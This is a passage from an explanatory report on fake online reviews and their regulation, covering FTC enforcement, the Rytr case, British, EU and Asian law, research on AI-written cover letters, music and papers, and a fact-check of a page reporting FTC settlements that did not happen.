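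Section 230 of the U.S. Communications Decency Act, which broadly protects websites from liability for what their users post, would probably have made stricter duties for them hard to defend in court. But the rule requires nothing of the companies with the best evidence, while the FTC usually has to start from a complaint.

Review summaries are a harder legal case than star averages because the platform's software writes them from customer reviews. If fake reviews distort a summary, the platform could argue that it had only organised content it hosted, while an opponent could argue that it had published a new and misleading statement.

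### Up to $53,088 per violation

The maximum fine per violation was $51,744 when the FTC issued the rule and has since risen to $53,088. Courts must weigh several statutory factors, may set much lower amounts, and decide how to count violations. Which? bought 19 reviews for its invented company, for as little as £4 each. If an American court counted each review as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be just over $1 million.

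In the earlier example, a fake review of a $25 kettle cost its seller about $19. A one in 2,800 chance of the maximum fine for each review would double that expected cost. The rule could therefore deter many sellers if they thought the FTC was likely to reach them, but many sellers and most brokers are overseas, where American fines are hard to collect.

The rule also helps the FTC recover money for customers faster. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that the agency could not use a legal provision it had commonly relied on to get money from companies that had deceived people. Without a specific rule, the FTC first had to win an administrative case and then prove dishonest or fraudulent conduct in a separate lawsuit. The rule lets it seek compensation in a single lawsuit.

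Shoppers and competitors cannot sue under the rule. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), they have brought class actions over similar conduct under state laws in Florida, California and Illinois, and have complained to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body.

### The first American cases

The FTC took no public action under the rule for 14 months. On 22 December 2025, it announced that staff had sent warning letters to ten companies (*FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with the Consumer Review Rule*, National Law Review, 2026). It did not name them. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives a company five business days to explain how it will comply and warns of a possible lawsuit. Its example of misconduct is a company that paid employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. A letter is not a finding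 that the company broke the rule, but a company that breaks the rule after receiving one will struggle to argue that it did not know about the ban.

In April 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a dietary supplement that they claimed would help children and teenagers grow taller. Most of the complaint concerned the lack of evidence for that claim. The FTC also alleged that the company had rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake reviews, and used invented social media profiles to praise the product. It identified conduct that occurred after its rule on fake reviews took effect.

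The next case, in May 2026, was against Premium Home Service. The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois alleged that the company advertised local home repair businesses that did not exist and posted five-star reviews for them. It then allegedly tried to pass customers' calls on to independent technicians. The scheme resembles Australia's ghost stores, except that the fake businesses offered home repairs.

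Both cases combine fake reviews with a more serious deception that would probably have been illegal even without the new rule, so they offer little evidence of how courts will treat an otherwise ordinary company that buys reviews of a decent product. National Law Review's account of the cases does not mention AI-written reviews.

In October 2026, the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation and related companies, which charged people for help stopping sextortion (threats to publish a victim's intimate pictures). A federal court temporarily halted the companies' activities (FTC, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports that the agency accused them of taking at least $60 million for help they did not provide and of paying Uber drivers to post fake testimonials with staged photographs. The companies also allegedly told customers to remove negative reviews if they wanted partial refunds.

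The paid testimonials are the kind of conduct the rule bans. However, Johnson (2026), in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services*, gives the FTC Act and the Telemarketing Act as the lawsuit's legal basis and does not mention the review rule, so the lawsuit cannot be counted as a third case under the rule. Making refunds conditional on removing a review would fall outside the rule anyway, unless the company also used one of the banned threats.

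### Rytr and the tools that write reviews

The FTC has also tried to act against the maker of an AI tool, Rytr, whose writing service offered subscribers a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC published a complaint against the company under the FTC Act rather than the new rule, which had not yet taken effect. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The commissioners approved the order in December 2024, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

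The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others, which can be illegal even if the supplier deceives nobody directly. It also argued that the service was unfair because it could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. According to the complaint, Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and the feature had "no or de minimis legitimate use".

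By December 2025, Ferguson chaired the FTC, and the agency reversed its position. President Trump had directed it in his AI Action Plan to reconsider past orders that burdened AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law, and it lifted the ban with Rytr's consent.

The order lists three situations in which supplying a tool for deception has been illegal. In the first, the supplier creates deceptive marketing material, but the complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have done so. In the second, the product is inherently deceptive, but the FTC noted that its complaint had acknowledged a lawful use, drafting a review for the customer to edit. In the third, the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint showed that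 some users generated thousands of reviews, but did not allege that Rytr knew of any illegal use or that anyone had published the reviews.

The unfairness argument failed for similar reasons. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The complaint identified no harmed shoppers and gave no evidence for its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use. Ferguson argued that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

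The FTC was right that the complaint had a gap in its evidence. An AI-generated review does not deceive shoppers until somebody posts it, and the agency had not shown that anyone did. The complaint's claim about legitimate use also looks too strong, since Amazon and Trustpilot both allow customers to use AI to write about real experiences.

The comparison with pencils is less convincing because a review generator, unlike a pencil, can make up a whole experience from a few words, including details of a meal the user never ate. There also seem to be few honest reasons for one user to generate thousands of reviews. A complaint might have succeeded under the third situation if it had connected those users to published fakes and shown that the company knew, and the FTC's order does not rule out such a complaint.

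Keeping the ban would probably not have reduced fake reviews much, because it applied to only one company and general chatbots can write reviews as easily as a dedicated tool.

### Britain's duty to take reasonable steps

Since 6 April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews, or reviews that hide that someone paid for them. It also bans offering these services to other businesses. Unlike the American rule, it requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes.

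The duty also covers information derived from reviews, such as star averages and rankings. That wording seems broad enough to include AI review summaries. A platform whose summary repeats praise from obviously fake reviews could then be liable for both the reviews and the summary.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, where previously it had to go to court. It can fine the business up to £300,000 or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is higher.

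The CMA had spent years investigating Google and Amazon under older law before its new powers took effect. In January 2025, Google gave undertakings, which are formal promises to a regulator, to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught using fake reviews, to block new reviews of them and, for repeat offenders, to remove existing reviews for at least six months. Amazon gave undertakings in June 2025 that cover both fake reviews and review hijacking, which the FTC left out of its rule. Both companies agreed to penalise people who post fake reviews as well as businesses that benefit from them.

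Google's public warnings are potentially the most useful of these measures, because shoppers penalise businesses with such alerts.

The CMA has also sent advisory letters to 54 businesses about their handling of reviews. On 27 March 2026, it opened its first review investigations under the new powers, into the car marketplace Autotrader, the review company Feefo, the funeral company Dignity, the delivery service Just Eat and the food company Pasta Evangelists. On 14 October, the CMA's Emma Cochrane wrote that all five investigations were continuing and that she expected to give an update "in the coming months" (Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*). The CMA has not found that any of the five broke the law.

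The five review cases make up a quarter of the 20 investigations the CMA has opened under the regime. It has moved faster on misleading prices, and by October 2026 it had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. It has imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026, none of them in the five review cases. Investigators can find a hidden delivery fee by going to the checkout page, but when they suspect a misleading review system, they need to learn how it handles reviews that the public never sees.

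Cochrane also warns businesses that asking staff to write reviews counts as commissioning them, even if the staff are not paid. According to the CMA's guidance on AI agents, existing consumer law applies to them too, so a company remains responsible for what its AI does. A shop could not excuse invented reviews by arguing that its marketing software had posted them.

### The European Union

The EU has banned certain fake review practices since 28 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. They are on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's blacklist of practices that are illegal in all circumstances. One entry prohibits traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews to promote products, and from misrepresenting genuine ones. Another prohibits a site from claiming that reviews come from people who bought or used the product if it has not taken reasonable steps to check.

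That second entry applies only to sites that claim their reviews come from real customers, so a site could avoid it by not making that claim. A separate duty partly closes this gap. A trader that shows reviews must tell shoppers whether and how it checks that they come from real customers, so a site that does no checks must say so. National authorities enforce these rules, and for widespread cross-border violations the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries affected.

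The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, payment account and identity document before letting the trader sell, and to make their best efforts to check that the information is reliable. Marketplaces run by small companies are exempt. The United States has a narrower law, the INFORM Consumers Act, which requires marketplaces to identify sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. These checks help investigators find the seller behind a campaign of fake reviews, unless the seller rented the account from somebody else.

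The Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content and to act on valid reports, but it does not impose a general duty to search for such content. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover.

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of AI systems as well as their users. Article 50 requires providers to mark generated text, pictures, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. A grammar checker that corrects a customer's review should qualify for this exemption, but a chatbot that turns three words into a paragraph probably would not.

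The EU AI Act may not change what readers of reviews see, because it requires a visible notice on AI-generated text only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, which a kettle review is unlikely to do. Businesses also have to disclose deepfakes, meaning generated pictures, audio or video that resemble real people, objects or places and would falsely appear authentic. That could apply to a realistic generated photograph of a product, depending on how regulators interpret "authentic". Disclosing such pictures would help buyers more than marking text, because a misleading picture can hide what the product looks like.

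Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The marks will be hard to use for screening reviews. A 33-word text has little room for a hidden pattern, and copying and pasting removes any label stored in the file. Someone who wants to fake reviews can also choose a model that adds no marks, so an honest customer is more likely than a broker to submit a marked review.

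The European Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative website design, influencer marketing and other problems that it thinks existing consumer law handles poorly. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the law will not apply for some time, and its effect on reviews is uncertain.

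### China, Japan and Singapore

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than the AI Act. Providers must add visible labels to much of what their AI systems generate and hidden labels to the file metadata. People who post AI content must declare it. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. The rules also ban removing or falsifying labels.

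China's rule on declaring AI-written content would apply to a customer's honest review written by a chatbot but not to false praise that a paid reviewer typed by hand. Other laws cover that reviewer's employer. The E-Commerce Law bans sellers from inventing transactions or reviews to mislead shoppers, and bans platforms from deleting customers' reviews of what they bought there. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, also bans using false reviews or malicious returns to harm a competitor. This covers sabotage, to which systems that punish sellers for suspicious praise are vulnerable.

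In October 2023, Japan banned advertising that consumers cannot recognise as advertising. The ban applies to the business behind the message, not the person who posts it. The Consumer Affairs Agency's first order under the ban, in June 2024, concerned a Tokyo clinic that offered patients discounts on flu vaccinations for high ratings on Google Maps. The case involved real patients and no fake accounts or AI. American regulators would treat the same offer as paying for positive reviews.

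Singapore's competition regulator used general consumer protection law against both the car-detailing firm and the businesses in its largest case. The penalty in that case was mainly publicity, since a public apology costs a business little money but lets customers learn what it did.

### Who has to act

The laws place the burden on different people, as the table shows.

| Law | Business that writes or buys fakes | Broker | Site that publishes reviews | Maker of the AI tool |
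|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review rule | Liable | Liable | No duty to check | No specific duty |
| UK consumer law | Liable | Liable | Must take reasonable steps against fakes | Possibly liable if it sells the tool for faking reviews |
| EU consumer law | Liable | Liable | Must explain its checks, and must check if it calls reviews genuine | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act | Must disclose deepfakes | Must disclose deepfakes | No specific duty for reviews | Must mark generated content |
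| China's labelling rules | Must declare AI content | Must declare AI content | Must check for AI labels | Must label generated content |

The American, British and EU bans on fake reviews target businesses, so an ordinary customer who accepts a refund in exchange for a five-star review usually risks losing only their account. Punishing individual reviewers would be expensive and unpopular, and would discourage them from giving evidence against review brokers, who are harder to find. But someone who earns $300 a month from reviews begins to look like a business. The FTC has said that individuals in the business of creating fake reviews can be liable, but it has not set a threshold.

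The strongest argument for putting duties on platforms is that one company can stop many campaigns, while regulators have to pursue sellers one by one. The FTC's ten letters and two cases can have reached only a small fraction of the trade, given the 1,500 products that He and colleagues sampled from Facebook groups alone. But a duty to remove fakes could lead platforms to remove honest reviews as a precaution, especially complaints that businesses dispute. To limit this risk, Britain's "reasonable steps" standard applies to a platform's system rather than to each mistake.

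Legal duties on the makers of AI tools are the weakest defence against fake reviews, because the text is the cheapest part of a fake. Labels may help more with pictures, because a generated image saves the seller expenses such as getting and photographing a product they do not have.

### Evidence that the rules work

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules has reduced the number of fake reviews. Before it issued its rule, the FTC predicted better deterrence and set out the likely benefits. Evidence on the cost of compliance was also limited. A trade association that surveyed its members received only 18 or 19 answers, and the judge who presided over the hearing decided that she could not tell whether costs would be minimal.

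Platforms' removal totals do not show whether the laws work. Trustpilot removed a much larger share of reviews in 2025, the year Britain's ban on fake reviews began, but better detection software or a larger number of fakes could also explain the rise.

The price of fake reviews is also an ambiguous sign of a law's effect. It should rise if the law scares brokers out of offering reviews, but fall if sellers become afraid to buy them, so researchers would also need to know how many reviews people buy. Osborne's October 2026 report describes sellers still recruiting reviewers on Facebook, so the bans have not ended the market, but the report cannot show whether the market has shrunk.

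Before the EU's bans took effect, European authorities checked how 223 websites handled reviews. In results published in January 2022, they could not confirm for 144 of the sites that traders were doing enough to ensure that reviews were authentic. Repeating the check would show whether sites now comply, though a site can formally comply and still publish many fake reviews.

A better test would compare similar products before and after a law took effect, in countries with and without it. He and colleagues' network method or Overgoor and colleagues' public-data method could show whether suspicious campaigns declined more on Amazon's British site after April 2025 than on its site in a country whose law had not changed. Amazon's systems are global, however, so improvements it made for the British regulator might also protect shoppers elsewhere, which would complicate the comparison.

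It would be easier to measure how quickly platforms remove fake reviews. In the 2019 and 2020 data, Amazon usually deleted them after the buying campaign had ended. If platforms had to publish how long fake reviews stay up, regulators could see whether a duty to take reasonable steps was shortening the period in which buying reviews is profitable.

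## What marketplaces suggest about AI and other shared sources of information

People rely on many kinds of writing by strangers besides reviews. Employers read application letters, scientists read one another's papers, and people with legal questions may read whatever page a search turns up. AI has made all of these easy to produce. Marketplaces have dealt with easily produced, dishonest text for longer than most institutions, so their experience may help predict what will happen elsewhere.

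### Why free text could stop informing readers

Besides giving facts about the applicant, a good application letter used to be evidence that its author had read the job description and thought about it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative if producing it takes less time, effort or money for people who have the quality in question than for people who lack it.

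Suppose a letter tailored to a small programming job improves an applicant's chances by enough to be worth $3. A programmer who knows the subject can write one in two minutes, which costs $1 of their time. Somebody who doesn't know it needs half an hour, which costs $10. Only the competent programmer will bother, so a tailored letter identifies one. If b is the benefit of sending the letter and c is the cost of writing it, the signal works when:

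$$c_{\text{able}} < b < c_{\text{unable}}$$

A language model cuts both costs to almost nothing. Both applicants send a tailored letter, and the employer learns nothing from it.

Text can also be evidence of an experience. A review that mentions a hotel's slow lift and thin walls used to suggest a real stay because few people would bother to invent such details, but a language model can now invent them in seconds.

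Readers who cannot tell honest text from false text will trust both less, so honest writers get less in return for their effort. Some may take less care and others may stop writing, which raises the share of false text and gives readers more reason to doubt. In the extreme case, bad products receive praise as often as good ones, so reviews carry no information.

This argument should fit application letters better than reviews, because it assumes that writing was a large part of the effort or expense of producing them. That was true of letters, but for a fake review with a "verified purchase" mark, the order and the refund always cost far more than the writing.

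### Application letters in a freelance market

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the argument on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. They analysed about 61,000 programming jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them.

A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18 on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the goal. Tailoring to the job counted double, and a letter almost identical to another by the same person got no points for tailoring. Among the scores the researchers checked, the model's matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' matched each other.

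Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a letter tailored it better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time spent was only about a minute and a half. The table shows what changed.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut that matched the effect of a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
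| Price cut that matched the effect of a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Share of jobs filled, relative to before | 100% | 97% |
| Share of jobs completed, relative to before | 100% | 99% |

"Better" here means one standard deviation above average. The later scores, times and price cuts come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

Applicants' letters improved but did less to help them get hired. Early on, a score three points higher raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. After the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, the gain shrank to about 10%. Letters from that tool averaged 11.9 points, but a high score no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well.

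Employers could not see who had used the tool. In the later period, hiring rates were flat across letter scores, although only 14% of applications were written with the tool (others may have been written with ChatGPT). A freelancer who still wrote a careful letter by hand therefore probably gained less from it, as the argument predicts. The argument also predicts that honest people will leave, but there is less sign of that, since applications per job more than doubled.

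Employers gave more weight to freelancers' past work, which a language model cannot supply. The site may have caused some of that increase, because it ranks applications mostly by reputation and an employer who receives 63 applications is likely to read the ones at the top. The change is hard on newcomers, who had no record to show and sent 21% of applications in the later period, up from 13%.

Galdin and Silbert's most dramatic figures come from a simulation in which letters carry no information. In it, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%. The real effect is probably smaller, because letters kept some of their value. The before-and-after figures may also reflect ChatGPT's ability to write code. Employers who once posted simple jobs may now do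 them themselves, and the remaining jobs may need a different kind of freelancer.

Other research suggests that the discount need not be the same for everyone. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI mostly improved weaker applicants' cover letters, but the improvements were in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so these applicants did not get more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show with a model that AI can increase or reduce the mistakes evaluators make. It could reduce them if, for example, employers used to reject good programmers for their poor English.

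### Ninety thousand songs a day

Listeners can judge a song by playing it, so unlike a letter or a review, it does not have to be evidence of anything. The streaming service Deezer has measured how many AI-generated songs are uploaded now that songs are almost free to make. It received 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, according to Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). By April 2026 the number was almost 75,000, or 44% of uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). It is now nearly 90,000, and more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

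These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and that share did not change between April and October. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had inflated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Listeners are not avoiding AI music because they can hear the difference. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell AI songs from a human one. Deezer attributes the few plays AI tracks get to its own measures, which include labelling the tracks, keeping them out of recommendations and paying no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. That is plausible, but Deezer also sells its detection software, and nobody has compared Deezer with a similar service that recommends AI tracks freely. New songs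 by unknown artists also seldom get many plays, whoever made them.

The case resembles the trade in fake reviews. AI made the song free to produce, but the fraudster still needs accounts to play it from, and Deezer can withhold the money even if the song sounds perfect.

### Papers whose authors have to explain them

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. In early November 2026, its public list for the 2027 conference had 1,665 papers. Its committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, also grew, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

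The committee's explanation is that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. It worries about the number of submissions, mediocre papers and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own work. A paper may no longer show that its authors understand the subject.

STOC responded by limiting each author to five papers, no longer hiding authors' names from reviewers, and making every paper public. Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so reviewers may have fewer than 1,665 to read. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

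These rules have counterparts in marketplaces. Amazon limits how many Kindle titles an account can publish in a day, and some people want review sites to check identities, which would take away some of reviewers' privacy just as STOC's rule takes away authors' anonymity. The video requirement would be much harder to adopt. A researcher whose career depends on a paper will spend half an hour explaining it, but a customer with nothing to gain won't do that to review a kettle.

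Papers are also easier to check than product reviews. A proof is right or wrong regardless of who or what wrote it, and a skilled reader, or in some cases a computer, can check it, whereas nobody can tell from a review whether the reviewer's kettle leaked. STOC mainly lacks reviewers' time, while review sites also lack a way to find out what is true. The committee calls its rules experiments, and it is too early to tell whether they work because authors will not hear its decisions until 1 February 2027.

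### Questions that people no longer post

The argument's last step, in which honest contributors stop, seems at first to fit Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) summarises research by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The decline has continued since. A study cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that it was concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors remained active.

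Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions disappeared by having an AI model classify 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where language models had the most training data.

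These figures are shares of all questions, so they do not show that people now ask more advanced questions than before. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced ones fell too.

The pattern suggests that people stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow because chatbots now answer them, not because they distrust the site's answers. The site banned AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT's release, and Reddit, where people go more for company than for answers, has had no comparable decline. Contributions can therefore fall without any loss of trust. The reasoning may also have moved to private chats, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* points out, but other people with the same problem can't read those chats.

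Something similar could happen to reviews, since guests wrote fewer of them for Tripadvisor hotels that had AI summaries. There is no sign so far that distrust is driving honest reviewers away. Yelp received slightly more reviews in 2025 than the year before, although scammers wrote some of the additional ones.

### Five settlements missing from the record

Some writing about fake reviews is itself doubtful. BGR Review's *FTC fake review rule 2026*, a web page by the founder of a company that advises businesses on reviews, reports that the FTC reached five settlements under its review rule between 9 and 28 April 2026, for a total of $27.4 million in penalties. The page gives a date, an amount and a type of violation for each, including $6.8 million on 14 April for AI-generated reviews.

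That would make this the most important news about the rule since it took effect, but other sources do not support it:

| Claim on the page | What other sources show |
|---|---|
| Five settlements under the rule in April | National Law Review, writing on 14 May, names one, with the makers of TruHeight |
| $6.8 million penalty for AI-generated reviews on 14 April | A law firm's day-by-day list of FTC actions has none that day |
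| A settlement on 18 April | That was a Saturday |
| A penalty for review hijacking | The FTC left review hijacking out of its rule |
| A statement by "Lina Khan, FTC chair" on 28 April | Andrew Ferguson was chairman |

The day-by-day list comes from *FTC Blog Updates* (Madigan and Pung, 2026). Ferguson's position is clear from the *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026), which he signed on 13 April. *Show Me The Money* (Mintz, 2026), a law firm's article dated 27 April, discusses two recent settlements with payments, of $4 million and $1.5 million. Four of the page's five such settlements would have been public by then. The page is also inconsistent. According to its summary, three businesses paid penalties for buying reviews, but its list contains only one.

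The two real settlements were much smaller. TruHeight's makers agreed to a $4 million judgment but have to pay only $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest, according to the FTC. The company's employees had written several thousand of its five-star reviews. Publishing.com, which sold courses on self-publishing, agreed to pay $1.5 million over its earnings claims, refunds, and reviews by insiders and rewarded customers. An account by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that the FTC brought this case under the general FTC Act, not the review rule. Together the two companies have to pay $2.25 million, less than a tenth of the page's total.

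No single omission from the lawyers' accounts proves much. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), written in August, mentions only the FTC's ten warning letters and leaves out TruHeight as well. But the FTC publicises its settlements, and it is hard to believe that lawyers who follow this field for a living would leave an $11.2 million penalty out of all five accounts. It is reasonable to conclude that the five settlements did not happen as described.

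Nothing on the page establishes whether a language model wrote it. People have always been able to invent a settlement, but precise dates, amounts and quotations used to suggest that somebody had done some research. A model can now produce them on request. Checking them is still slow: testing this one page took several documents, and most readers would not look beyond the page itself.

### Where the comparison holds and fails

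Three features of marketplaces helped them cope with dishonest text before AI. They keep records of who bought what, so a platform can look for suspicious patterns however good the wording is. They offer refunds, so a buyer misled by a review can often get the money back, and the platform can spot a problem when returns rise. They also have an owner who can remove a seller.

Freelancer.com has a record of completed jobs, and employers came to rely on it more. Deezer controls its recommendations and royalties, and STOC has a committee that can change the rules in a year. In each case, somebody could replace the lost signal with another.

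The open web mostly lacks all three. Nobody records whether the author of a legal guide read the settlement, and readers can't return bad advice. Search engines can rank a page lower, but nobody can remove its author from the web. Feedback is also weaker, because the owner of a leaking kettle notices the leak and can warn others, while a business that believed the five settlements were real might never learn that they were invented.

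Many claims on the web are easier to check than product reviews because they concern public facts, such as what the FTC announced on a given day. A shopper cannot look up somebody else's experience of a pillow. An AI assistant could check many of these public facts if it consulted official sources instead of repeating the most detailed page. Otherwise it would spread any mistakes on that page, much as review summaries can amplify fakes.

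A marketplace's owner does not always share its customers' interests, since the marketplace can profit while they trust reviews more than they should. No single company has that conflict of interest across the whole web, though many web pages exist to sell something.

### The case against alarm

Reviews were unreliable long before language models, and people kept using them. The Facebook groups, refunds and invented customers all predate these models, and TruHeight's employees wrote thousands of reviews without AI. Stated trust in reviews has also held up in surveys.

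Hiring on Freelancer.com barely changed even though cover letters became much less useful to employers. They may have hired somewhat less able workers, but the market did not break down.

AI also helps people catch fakes, since it can spot generated text and read reviews in bulk. It makes writing easier for honest people too, such as customers who review a meal in a language they barely speak and sellers who cannot write in their buyers' language.

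Steady trust suggests that the spiral in the general argument has not begun, since it starts when readers become suspicious. But readers who keep trusting text that has become less reliable will make more mistakes, and in the simulations of Amazon such mistakes harmed shoppers far more than suspicion did.
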